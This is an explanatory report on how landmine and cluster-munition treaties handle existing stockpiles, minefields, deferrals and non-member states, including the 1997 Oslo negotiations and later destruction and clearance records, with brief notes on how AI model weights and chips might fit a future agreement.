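# How arms control treaties treat existing weapons and non-member states, and what this means for agreements on frontier AI

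## Basic terms: treaties, mines, cluster munitions and AI models

In arms control treaties, states agree to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. The Mine Ban Treaty, signed in Ottawa in December 1997 and in force since 1999, prohibits anti-personnel mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, in force since 2010, prohibits cluster munitions. When these two bans were negotiated, armies already held tens of millions of the weapons and had left many more in the ground. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. They are holdout states, meaning states that stay outside a treaty although they have, or could build, what it restricts.

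That history raises two questions, which are what happens to existing weapons when a ban begins and whether the ban constrains states that refuse to join it. Both now apply to frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies have already released many such models, and some of the states able to build them might well stay out of any agreement to limit them.

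### The weapons

An anti-personnel mine is an explosive charge that goes off when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. Once soldiers have placed it on or under the ground, anyone can set it off, whether an enemy soldier the next day or a farmer forty years later. Some mines still in place date from the two World Wars, according to *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026), a United Nations news report carried by Global Issues. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, including non-persistent ones, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. It does not cover mines that only a vehicle can set off.

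A cluster munition is a shell, rocket, missile or bomb that opens, usually in the air, and scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. These explosives are called submunitions, and under the convention's definition each weighs less than 20 kilograms. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), the 42 parties that have finished destroying their declared stocks eliminated 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, an average of about 120 each.

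Many submunitions fail to explode on landing. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) compares these duds to landmines, because they can kill and injure for years until someone finds and destroys them. In 2025, a year of heavy use in Ukraine, duds caused 117 of the 1,063 known cluster munition casualties, and attacks caused the other 946. In Laos, submunitions that aircraft dropped more than fifty years ago still kill farmers and children.

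Mines show the same pattern on a larger scale. Campaigners counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other unexploded ordnance in 2025, about 84% of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). This total overstates the toll of mines alone because it includes shells and bombs that failed to explode. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half, to 1,602, in the year after the Assad government fell, as large numbers of civilians returned home to places where the war had left explosives.

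### How a state becomes bound

Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state to its terms. A signatory has declared that it intends to join, and until it does, it has little obligation beyond not defeating the treaty's purpose. It becomes a party, meaning a state legally bound by the treaty, by ratifying it. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main rulebook for such agreements, defines ratification as the international act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound. A state that never signed can become a party in one step, called accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of select depositary terms*.

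Lebanon, for example, joined the Mine Ban Treaty only recently. Its governments had taken an interest in the treaty since the early 2000s but had cited the security situation as an obstacle. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved accession by decree in January 2026 and that Lebanon deposited the formal document with the United Nations on 1 May. The treaty took effect for Lebanon on 1 November, under a rule that sets the date for new members as the first day of the sixth month after deposit (quoted on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention website's *Lebanon* page). Lebanon's deadlines run from that date, not from 1997, so it has until November 2030 to destroy any stockpile and until November 2036 to clear its minefields.

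Each treaty also needed a minimum number of ratifications before it bound any state. The Mine Ban Treaty needed 40 and the cluster munition ban needed 30. Ratifications from any states counted, so powerful states that disliked the treaties could not keep them from entering into force by refusing to ratify. By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has never entered into force because several of them have refused.

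A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a provision for itself. Many treaties permit reservations, but the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions both forbid them. A government that wants an exception must therefore get it into the text during negotiations or stay outside the treaty.

A treaty creates duties only for states that have consented to it, but customary international law can also bind states that signed nothing. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as law. A state that objected openly and persistently while the rule was forming is usually exempt. A norm is a shared standard of conduct that can influence states whether or not any law binds them to it. Article 21 of the *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, for example, obliges parties to promote the convention's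 norms and to make their "best efforts" to discourage non-members from using cluster munitions.

Whether norms have much effect is harder to establish. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter history, credits the Mine Ban Treaty with making mines shameful, and reports that even the major states outside the treaty largely avoided using them for years. But a state may leave mines in storage because it is not fighting a war in which they would help, and outside observers cannot distinguish this from respect for a norm. The informative cases are those in which a state outside the treaty had a military reason to use mines.

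### Consensus and voting

How negotiators make decisions affects how strict a rule is and who accepts it. Where talks need consensus, every participant has a veto. In the mid-1990s, governments discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. They produced Amended Protocol II of 1996, which restricts landmines but does not ban them. Global Rift attributes this modest result to the consensus rule, since the states that used mines most would not agree to stricter limits.

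Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then moved the issue out of the consensus forum. At the close of a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, he called on states to negotiate and sign a ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997, according to a United Nations legal history (2010). Negotiators settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let them decide disputed points by a two-thirds vote. The ban on cluster munitions came about in much the same way a decade later. Governments in the consensus forum spent nearly seven weeks of 2008 on the subject without agreeing on a text, while a separate group of states adopted a ban in Dublin.

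When states adopt a treaty text by vote, no single state can block it, but a state that expects to lose the vote can decline to join. The United States, Russia, China and India are all parties to Amended Protocol II, which is weak, but none of them has joined the stricter Mine Ban Treaty.

Parties to the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* also continue to vote now that it is in force. A majority of those present and voting can grant a state more time to destroy its stocks, and two-thirds can adopt an amendment, which binds only the parties that accept it.

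### Who is outside in late 2026

*Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by ICBL-CMC, the joint campaign against landmines and cluster munitions, counted 166 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty in October 2025 and 31 states outside it. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reported that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals that December and that Finland and Poland were to follow early in 2026. With these withdrawals and Lebanon's accession, the treaty has 162 parties, the figure given in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the demining charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), and 35 states are outside it. The 162 include Ukraine, which says that it has suspended the treaty for the duration of its war, although the treaty has no provision for this.

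The cluster munition ban has 112 parties and 12 signatories. Human Rights Watch adds these together and writes of 124 member countries, but the 12 are not yet bound. The main states outside one or both bans are these:

| States | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, South Korea | Never joined | Never joined |
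| Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Poland | Left, December 2025 to February 2026 | Never joined |
| Lithuania | Left, December 2025 | Left, March 2025 |
| Ukraine | Party, claims to have suspended it | Never joined |
| Romania, Thailand, Türkiye | Party | Never joined |

### What "already deployed" can mean

Mines and cluster munitions that are "already out there" can be in at least four conditions, and the law treats each differently.

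- **Stockpiled.** The weapons sit in a depot under the state's control. A party to the Mine Ban Treaty must destroy them within four years, and a party to the cluster munition ban within eight.
- **Laid or fired.** The weapons are in the ground, often in places that nobody recorded. Both treaties allow ten years for clearance, with extensions. The duty falls on the state that controls the land, whoever put the weapons there. Where one party's forces fired cluster munitions onto another's territory before joining, the convention only "strongly encouraged" the first to help the second.
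- **Held by an ally on one's territory.** A foreign army may keep its own stocks at a base in a country that has joined the ban. The cluster munition ban requires a party to destroy stocks under its "jurisdiction and control", whereas for clearance the phrase is "jurisdiction or control". A host government can have legal jurisdiction over a base without controlling what is in the bunkers, so a good deal can turn on the "and".
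- **In production.** Here there is no period of grace. A party must stop making the weapon on the day the treaty takes effect for it. Outside the treaties "producer" is a loose label: ICBL-CMC's 2025 list of mine producers has 12 states on it, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines at the time. The others had not promised never to do so.

A rule on AI models would mostly have to cover files. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Engineers measure this training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), and regulators often use it as a rough proxy for a model's capability. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each,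 takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

"Deployed" again covers several situations:

- **Weights held privately.** The developer keeps the weights on its own machines and may not have told anyone outside that the model exists. It can delete them, but an inspector would find it hard to confirm that no copy remains.
- **Hosted models.** Users send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and never receive the weights. The provider can end access in an afternoon. It still has the weights when it has done so.
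- **Downloaded open weights.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. After that nobody knows how many copies there are or where, users can alter theirs, and no one can recall them. A model can also end up here by accident. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.
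- **The chips.** Running a large model for many users takes a lot of specialised hardware, most of it in data centres. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and nobody can copy them the way they copy a file. The same chips can run a permitted model or a forbidden one, however, so finding them does not show what they are doing.

When a deminer lifts a mine, one fewer remains in the ground, whereas deleting a downloaded AI model removes one copy out of an unknown number.

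### Ways of softening a rule

A carve-out is any provision that removes a weapon, place, use or actor from a rule. Small carve-outs are common even in strict treaties. The mine and cluster munition bans both let parties keep a limited number of the weapons to train people to detect and clear them. Larger carve-outs, and the delays that negotiators bargain over alongside them, mostly take a few forms.

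Grandfathering allows things that existed before a set date to continue under the old terms, permanently or for a time. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 applies this to states by recognising as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

A transition period is a fixed time during which a party may keep or use something before the rule applies in full. For example, the Mine Ban Treaty gives each party four years to destroy its stockpiled mines. This transition period is narrow because the party may keep the mines during those years but may not lay them.

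Technical exclusions depend on how a weapon works, not its age. Under the *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a weapon does not count as a cluster munition if it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. A manufacturer can design a new weapon to fit such an exclusion, but not to fit one based on a past cut-off date.

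A geographic exemption means that a rule does not apply in a particular place. The United States sought such an exemption for its mines on the Korean Peninsula in the 1997 negotiations.

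## The nine-year delay granted in Geneva in 1996 and refused in Oslo in 1997

In May 1996, governments negotiating in Geneva agreed to allow nine years before a new rule on landmines applied in full, and wrote this delay into Amended Protocol II. China and Russia later joined the protocol and used the delay. In September 1997, at the Oslo talks on the Mine Ban Treaty, the United States asked for nine years before it gave up certain mines, and the states drafting the treaty refused. The United States left the talks and has never joined the ban.

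An army could use the delay in the Geneva protocol to modify its mines and then keep them, while the delay in the American proposal was for phasing mines out.

### What the Geneva protocol required

Amended Protocol II lets armies keep using anti-personnel mines that meet technical standards meant to protect civilians after the fighting. Many mines have plastic cases and so little metal that a deminer's detector can miss them. The protocol's Technical Annex therefore requires every anti-personnel mine to produce a signal at least as strong as that of 8 grams of iron. Manufacturers had to build the metal into mines made after 1 January 1997, but armies could attach it to older mines before laying them.

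The annex also sets standards for self-destruction and self-deactivation, in which a mine stops working because a component such as a battery runs out. No more than 10% of mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

These standards apply to all anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. Mines that soldiers lay directly have to meet them only outside fenced, marked and guarded minefields. Inside such a minefield, an army may use mines that stay live indefinitely, so long as a detector can find them.

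The protocol is even more lenient about mines already in the ground. States can attach conditions when they join, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* reproduces them. France and South Korea declared that the detectability rule did not oblige them to remove or replace mines they had already laid, and Israel declared that the rule did not apply to such mines. Some duties begin at the "cessation of active hostilities", which South Korea interprets as the point when a stable peace on the peninsula replaces the 1953 armistice.

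A state that could not meet the standards at once could declare, on joining the protocol, that it would defer compliance for up to nine years. The deferral covered only existing stock, which meant mines made before 1997 for the detectability standard and mines made before the protocol entered into force for the other standards. During the deferral, the state had to minimise its use of substandard mines "to the extent feasible", which left each army to judge what was feasible.

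### The six states that took the delay

Six countries declared a deferral, according to UN Geneva (2007). Hungary explicitly declined one and promised to destroy its whole stockpile by the end of 2000. The table combines the declarations with the list Mark Hiznay (2008) gave on behalf of Human Rights Watch in *Statement on General Observations, 10th Annual Conference of States Parties*.

| State | Protocol in force for it | What it deferred | What it had told other parties by November 2007 |
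|---|---|---|---|
| China | May 1999 | Detectability, self-destruction and self-deactivation | Its mines would meet the standards before the deadline |
| Pakistan | September 1999 | Detectability, self-destruction and self-deactivation | It had made the changes |
| Ukraine | June 2000 | Self-destruction and self-deactivation | General support for the protocol, nothing specific on the deferral |
| Latvia | February 2003 | Detectability | Its deferral had ended on 19 July 2007 |
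| Belarus | September 2004 | Self-destruction and self-deactivation, for mines laid directly | It no longer used substandard mines |
| Russia | September 2005 | Detectability, self-destruction and self-deactivation | General measures, nothing specific on the deferral |

The nine years ran from the protocol's entry into force on 3 December 1998, regardless of when a state joined, so every deferral ended on 3 December 2007. China had more than eight years of deferral, while Russia, which joined late, had 27 months. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, each state's deadlines run from the date it becomes a party.

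It is harder to establish whether the six complied. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2010) covers the parties' meeting on 6 November 2007, four weeks before the deadline. China was the most specific of the large states, saying it had destroyed more than 50 tons of obsolete mines and had begun modifying the rest. Russia described new national technical requirements and a plan to destroy obsolete mines, but did not say whether its remaining mines met the standards. Speaking for Human Rights Watch, Steve Goose complained in *Statement on the Mine Ban Treaty, CCW Ninth Annual Conference* (2007) that even Pakistan, the one state he thought had clearly announced compliance, had given the subject a single sentence.

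The meeting's *Final Document* (United Nations, 2007) welcomed declarations from Belarus, China and Latvia that their deferrals were over. It asked the states that had deferred to formally withdraw their declarations of deferral and report what they had done. A year later Hiznay told the next conference that the deadline had passed with "so little transparency" on whether and how states had met it. No other party had asked them about this.

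The protocol has no inspectors, so outsiders must rely almost entirely on what states say about their own compliance. Russia's case shows how little such statements establish. One of its diplomats asserted full compliance in 2009. Landmine Monitor's *Russian Federation* records that Russia destroyed more than 464,000 anti-personnel mines in 2010 that did not meet international requirements, so it still held such mines more than two years after the deadline. The protocol restricts how states use and transfer substandard mines but does not require states to destroy them, so even an inspector who found a depot full of them would not have found a violation.

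Campaigners objected to more than the secrecy. Goose argued that the protocol legitimised mines, since governments could cite it when using them, and that it had prompted India, Pakistan and South Korea to make new models that met its standards. New mines were certainly being made. According to Hiznay, South Korea had reported that the company Hanwha was producing self-destructing ones. But the protocol may not have made things worse, because without it all three countries could have gone on making older, more dangerous types. Australia and Japan, which had both joined the ban, defended the protocol in 2007 as a way of reaching countries that were not ready to give mines up.

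### The choice of forum

Canada's push for a ban became known as the Ottawa Process, a series of meetings open to any state that supported a ban. For most of 1997 the United States attended only as an observer. It wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva whose 61 members decided by consensus.

In July 1997 Ralph Earle, a senior US arms control official, pointed out that more than half of the conference's members had not endorsed the Ottawa talks. He estimated that those countries accounted for at least half of the world's past activity with mines, and said a ban would have to include them to cut off the supply. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, had argued the previous autumn that major producers were unlikely to join an agreement they had not helped to write.

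The journalist Jim Wurst, in *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, reported both arguments and offered a counterexample to Lavrov's. China and France joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nearly 25 years after it opened for signature, although neither had helped to draft it. But that treaty let both countries keep their nuclear weapons, while a mine producer that joined the Ottawa treaty would have to give up its mines, which weakens the comparison.

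The American plan failed because the Conference on Disarmament could not start work. Members could veto its decisions for reasons unrelated to mines, and it had failed to agree on an agenda for 1997 partly because many non-aligned members would not take up other subjects unless it also negotiated on nuclear disarmament. Its only step on mines was to appoint a coordinator to consult on a possible mandate, and it could agree to that only after the Syrian delegate left the room.

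On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the final negotiations opened in Oslo, the United States announced that it would join them after all.

### What the United States asked for

According to Erik Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, the United States initially wanted an exemption for Korea, a narrower definition of an anti-personnel mine, stronger verification, and a delay. Either the treaty would not enter into force until a majority of mine producers and users had ratified it, or states could defer parts of it for nine years. The first option would have let the states least willing to give up mines decide whether the treaty ever took effect. The second became the main subject of the negotiation.

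In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997), President Bill Clinton argued for keeping mines in Korea. Some 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, 27 miles from Seoul, and expected mines to slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived. He argued that the mines in the demilitarised zone did not add to the humanitarian problem because no civilians lived there.

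During the conference the delegation gave up the permanent exemption for Korea. It instead sought a nine-year deferral of certain provisions, which would have allowed it to keep stockpiling mines there, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. A senior official told Salon's *Newsreal* that the military needed nine years to develop and test a replacement. The leading candidate was a pair of drones, one to watch for advancing troops from 40,000 feet and the other to drop cluster bombs on them from 20,000 feet.

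The American demand on anti-tank mines concerned the devices that protect them. An enemy soldier can disarm an anti-tank mine by hand, so armies add devices that explode when someone tampers with the mine. The draft permitted such a device if it was part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. Three American systems instead used a ring of separate anti-personnel mines set off by tripwires, which aircraft or artillery scattered together with a cluster of anti-tank mines. The United States proposed adding "or near" to the definition of a permitted device, which would have made the ring legal.

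Clinton thought it unfair that the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems but banned the American ones, which deactivated or destroyed themselves after a battle. The other side objected that nobody could say how near an anti-tank mine the exempted mines had to be. An army could have laid ordinary anti-personnel mines around an anti-tank mine and called them protection. One negotiator compared the proposal to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The demand also had no end date, so the United States would have kept the mines in its anti-tank systems after the nine years.

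Accounts differ on a further American demand, the right to leave the treaty when attacked. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin 1997), the fullest account of the conference, counts it among the minimum American demands. Salon describes it as a right for victims of aggression to withdraw after six months. Under the treaty's Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is then at war it remains bound until the war ends. The American proposal would have let a state that was attacked leave during the war. Clinton's statement is the best evidence of what kept the United States out. He named two requirements, an adequate transition period and the anti-tank mines, and did not mention withdrawal.

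The United States reduced its demands as the conference went on. Clinton said that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had modified their position three times. Late in the talks, he and Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, discussed by telephone whether the United States might drop every demand except a long deferral. Campaigners and the strongest supporters of a ban denounced the idea. The Americans then withdrew, and Clinton announced on 17 September that he could not sign. The conference adopted the text the next day.

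### Why the other states refused

The two-thirds rule made the draft hard to change. If all 90 full participants voted, an amendment needed 60 votes, so 31 opponents could defeat it.

Velin estimates that African states made up about a third of the participants, enough to block an amendment with little or no outside help. Several, above all Angola and Mozambique, had some of the worst minefields in the world. The African states wanted an immediate ban without exceptions, and they stayed united. The chairman, the South African ambassador Jacob Selebi, judged where the majority lay without taking a vote, and the United States withdrew rather than force one that it expected to lose.

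Supporters of the ban also worried that an exception for the United States in Korea could lead other governments to ask for their own. Some had requests ready. Venezuela wanted to keep the right to use mines when its security was seriously threatened, and Japan wanted its own grace period. Kuwait and Turkey objected that the text did not meet their security needs. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American demands.

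Some delegates also argued that concessions would achieve too little. In the corridors, they told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, however far the others went to satisfy Washington. They were probably right about both countries. China stayed away, and Russia, attending as an observer, called the text an obstacle to a global ban. But these delegates were treating American membership mainly as a way to attract China and Russia, so their argument does not settle whether American membership alone was worth some weakening of the text.

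The conference lengthened the deadline for destroying stockpiles from three years to four, after Chile, Spain and Finland had asked for much longer. But it would not give parties time to keep laying mines.

### The case for giving the United States more

Clinton replied that the problem would persist until mine-producing countries stopped making, selling and using mines. He wanted to bring those countries in through the Conference on Disarmament. He also objected to being grouped with Russia and China. The United States had already destroyed 1.5 million long-lived mines and would destroy as many more by 1999, except for those in Korea. Some ban supporters shared part of his concern. Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, welcomed the text but warned that important users and producers would have nothing to do with it.

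Critics also said the treaty gave parties weak means of checking on one another. An early draft provided for "verification" and "on-site challenge inspection", but both terms disappeared after a meeting of experts in Bonn in April 1997. In the final text, each party reports on its own mines every year, others can ask it questions, and a majority can send a fact-finding mission for up to 14 days. Germany had wanted stronger checks and the United States had pressed for them too, while Mexico at first opposed verification altogether. When the United States left, stronger checks lost one of their larger supporters. A senior source told Velin that the loose verification and the definitions had ended the chance of bringing in Russia, China and India.

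How much the Oslo treaty's limited verification mattered depends on what a cheat could gain. One Western negotiator told Wurst that a few hundred hidden mines would not undermine the treaty in the way that a secret nuclear test would undermine a test ban, because the harm came from laying mines in large numbers. Widespread use is also hard to conceal, since it leaves casualties. Production and stockpiles are easier to conceal, because mines are easy to make, smuggle and hide, and another diplomat doubted that any mission could keep track of them. But the Geneva protocol had even less verification, so this weakness was not much of a reason to take Geneva as the model.

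### What each approach produced

Amended Protocol II has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocole sur l'interdiction ou la limitation de l'emploi des mines*, the official treaty record, compared with 162 for the Mine Ban Treaty. Its parties may make, keep and use mines that meet its standards, which the Mine Ban Treaty forbids. Most of the protocol's members also belong to the ban and must follow its stricter rules. Landmine Monitor (2014) listed only ten protocol members that did not belong to the ban: China, Georgia, India, Israel, Morocco, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Sri Lanka and the United States.

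Those ten include most of the military powers that the Ottawa Process failed to attract, which is the best argument for the consensus forum. Several still take part in the protocol's routine business, and a 2025 United Nations conference document lists annual reports from China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and South Korea. But in 2008 Hiznay named a dozen states that stockpiled mines and belonged to neither treaty, among them Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Syria.

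Goose called the protocol "largely irrelevant" in 2007, but it has since become more relevant. Although Sri Lanka has joined the ban, five countries have left it since December 2025, and all five remain parties to the protocol. The protocol is now the main treaty limit on anti-personnel mines for 14 states. One of the five, Latvia, deferred the detectability rule in 2002 and later accepted a total ban, but the protocol is now its main treaty limit again.

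The strict text also drove away fewer states than people in Oslo expected. Estimates at the time ranged from 70 signatures to a little over 100, and 122 states signed that December. Japan, Spain, Venezuela and Australia signed after leaving open whether they would, as did Greece, which observers thought would refuse. Turkey, Kuwait and Finland had objected to the text or rejected it, but they joined between 2003 and 2012. Governments that had asked for more time or an exception often accepted the treaty without either, although Finland later withdrew.

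The evidence only partly shows whether a treaty with a Korean exemption would have done better. The exemption alone would not have won Clinton's signature, because he also required the change on anti-tank mines. Even if he had signed, the treaty would have needed approval by two-thirds of the US Senate, or 67 senators if all 100 voted. A 1997 bill to restrict American use of mines had 60 co-sponsors, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty.

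Some evidence also suggests that the United States would still have wanted mines that the treaty banned when the nine years ran out. Clinton ordered the Pentagon to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006, the date the United States had sought in Oslo. But in November 2007 the American delegate in Geneva told the protocol's other members that her government recognised the military usefulness of landmines and authorised their purchase and use, provided that they were detectable and short-lived. Joining the treaty might have changed that position, because the United States would then have had to break the treaty or leave it to keep the mines.

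## Destroying existing mines under the Mine Ban Treaty

The states that joined the Mine Ban Treaty without the United States also had stockpiles of mines, and many had minefields on their territory. The treaty has no grandfathering clause, but it gives each party time to destroy the mines it already has.

### What stops at once and what can wait

From the day the treaty takes effect for a state, Article 1 bans it from using, developing, producing or acquiring anti-personnel mines, transferring them to anyone, or helping others do any of these things. Later articles deal with the mines it already has.

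Article 4 gives each party four years to destroy its stockpile. According to the treaty text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, the article covers mines that a party "owns or possesses, or that are under its jurisdiction or control". The cluster munition ban joins "jurisdiction" and "control" with "and" instead, so the Mine Ban Treaty leaves a host government less room to ignore an ally's mines on its territory.

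Article 5 gives a party ten years to clear its minefields, and until then it must mark and fence them to keep civilians out. A party that cannot finish in time may ask the other members for up to ten more years. It has to explain the delay, what money and equipment it has, and how the remaining mines affect people nearby. A majority of the parties present and voting decides whether to grant the extension. The party can ask for another when that one runs out, and the treaty sets no limit on the number of extensions.

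Article 3 lets a party keep some mines for developing and teaching ways to detect, clear and destroy them. It may keep only the "minimum number absolutely necessary", and the treaty gives no figure. The same article allows a party to send mines abroad for destruction, which would otherwise be an illegal transfer.

Under Article 7, a new party has 180 days to report its stockpile, its known and suspected minefields, the mines it is keeping for training and its progress in destroying the rest. It must update the report by 30 April each year.

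### Why minefields can get an extension and stockpiles cannot

Article 4 has no extension clause. The treaty does not explain why it treats stockpiles and minefields differently, but an army can count the mines in its depots before the treaty takes effect and plan their destruction, while the soldiers and rebels who laid minefields often kept no records. Angola's reasons for needing more time include missing records, mines laid in irregular patterns and mines with very little metal, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025), an official report that uses the treaty's formal name. Survey teams also keep finding minefields that nobody had listed. ICBL-CMC found that these discoveries increased the known contaminated area in seven parties in 2024.

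Governments also have different motives for delaying the destruction of stockpiled mines and of mines already in the ground. An army can still lay stockpiled mines, so a government that won extra years to destroy them would keep a military option for those years. Old mines in a country's own fields mostly hurt its own people, and the government usually gains little by leaving them there. The cluster munition ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention are more lenient about stockpiles and allow extra time for destroying them.

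### Stockpiles: 55 million mines destroyed, 3.6 million left

By late 2025, 94 parties had destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Another 67 had no stockpiles to destroy, though some held mines for training. Sri Lanka was the last to finish, in October 2021, months before its deadline.

Most parties met the four-year deadline. Human Rights Watch's *Landmine Stockpiles and Their Destruction* (2019) reports that parties destroyed the vast majority of these mines in that time, and attributes this to the treaty's cooperative approach to compliance. But states had begun destroying mines before the treaty entered into force in March 1999, and many of the governments that joined wanted to get rid of their mines anyway, so the deadline only partly explains the destruction.

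A handful of states missed the deadline for destroying their stockpiles, and Belarus, Greece and Ukraine missed it by many years. Belarus and Ukraine inherited millions of Soviet PFM mines, small plastic mines that aircraft and rockets scatter over a wide area. A PFM contains a liquid explosive, cannot safely be taken apart and gives off toxic fumes when it burns, so destroying large numbers of them requires a purpose-built plant. Belarus had about 3.4 million PFMs and a deadline of 1 March 2008. It could not afford a plant and finished only in 2017, after the European Union paid for one.

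Greece had the same deadline and reported a stockpile of 1,568,167 mines. It sent them to a contractor's plant in Bulgaria, where an explosion in October 2014 killed 15 people and halted the work. In May 2023 Greece signed a new agreement with a Croatian company. Greece still had 261,347 mines at the end of 2024. In June 2025 it told other parties that shipments and destruction had been on hold since January while the company improved its plant.

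Greece's reports also made its progress hard to follow. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Stockpile Destruction and Mines Retained to the Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) welcomed the transfer of more than 100,000 mines to Croatia but urged Greece to report how many had been destroyed there. Greece had just reported that 35,000 had been destroyed since the previous November. The Turkish news agency Anadolu (2025) reported that by December 2025 Greece had sent more than 260,000 mines to Croatia and destroyed over 81,000 in five months, with further work planned for 2026 and 2027. On that schedule, Greece will finish about 19 years late.

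Ukraine's deadline for destroying its stockpile was 1 June 2010. It has destroyed 3,438,948 mines, just over half its original stock, and still declares 3,364,433, nearly all of them PFMs. The declared figure is an old total that nobody has been able to check. Ukraine says it cannot count the mines until Russian forces leave, because some depots may be in occupied areas or may have been hit by missiles. It says it will destroy the mines once the fighting stops and it has recovered its territory.

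The war explains only part of this delay. Ukraine was already almost twelve years late when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and its declared total has not changed since 2020. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 put some mines out of reach, but these account for only 605 mines in the declared stock, all of another type. An older list by the ICBL, the landmine half of ICBL-CMC, showed Ukraine with 4.9 million mines. By 2020 the country had got rid of about 1.5 million of them, so it could evidently do the work when it had a plant and money.

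The other members have responded mildly. They classify Greece and Ukraine as non-compliant, but the treaty provides no penalty. At their meeting in December 2025, they "recognised the importance" of both countries presenting a plan with dates and reporting on progress, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). Greece gave an update, but Ukraine is not listed among the states that took part.

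The lack of an extension clause for stockpile destruction has had mixed effects. Greece and Ukraine took extra years anyway, without submitting the detailed plan and budget required of parties that want more time for clearance. But no state has been able to present a late stockpile as an approved one, and later members had no approved extension to cite when planning their own four years. Most parties finished on time, so the strict rule probably did more good than harm, though nobody can know how many would have asked for extensions if they could.

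### Minefields: repeated extensions

Clearance has gone much more slowly. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 31 parties that had finished since 1999, most recently Oman. Croatia followed in 2026, according to *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026* (2026), by the demining charity Norwegian People's Aid. Croatia's original deadline was in 2009, so it finished 17 years late.

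In 2014 the parties set a goal of completing all clearance by 2025, but only five more had finished by late 2025. Officially, 34 parties, including Croatia, still had clearance to complete in December 2025. ICBL-CMC counted 32 with current deadlines, of which 26 had been clearing mines for 20 years or more. The researcher Katrin Atkins told UN News (2025) that 2030 seemed to have replaced 2025 as the target. One reason for the delays is a lack of money. The United States, the largest donor in 2024, froze its funding for the whole sector in 2025.

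Teams cleared 162.88 square kilometres worldwide in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81% of the cleared land. Parties reported "releasing" a much larger area in 2024, 1,115 square kilometres, but 80% of it was released through non-technical survey. In these surveys, staff study records and interview residents, then remove land from the list of suspected areas without searching it. This sensibly avoids digging up safe fields, but it removes no mines. At least 65 states and other areas, in and outside the treaty, still have known or suspected minefields, MAG reports.

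MAG (2025) said in a statement at the December 2025 meeting that fourteen parties had asked for more time there. Four of the extensions granted show how differently states use the same clause.

- **Angola** had promised to finish by the end of 2025 and received another five years. It released 5.5 square kilometres in 2024 and had 57 left. At that pace it needs about ten years, and the new deadline was only six years away. The other parties asked for an updated plan by April 2028, with annual targets and a detailed budget.
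- **Cambodia** received its third extension, to the end of 2030, as the state news agency reports in AKP's *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* (2025). Its first deadline was in 2010.
- **Burkina Faso** had told the other parties that it had no minefields. Armed groups have since laid improvised mines there, and it now has until the end of 2028 to survey them.
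- **Argentina** received three years, to March 2029, for land it does not control. It claims the Falkland Islands, which Britain governs. Britain says that it has cleared the islands and that no duty to clear them can remain.

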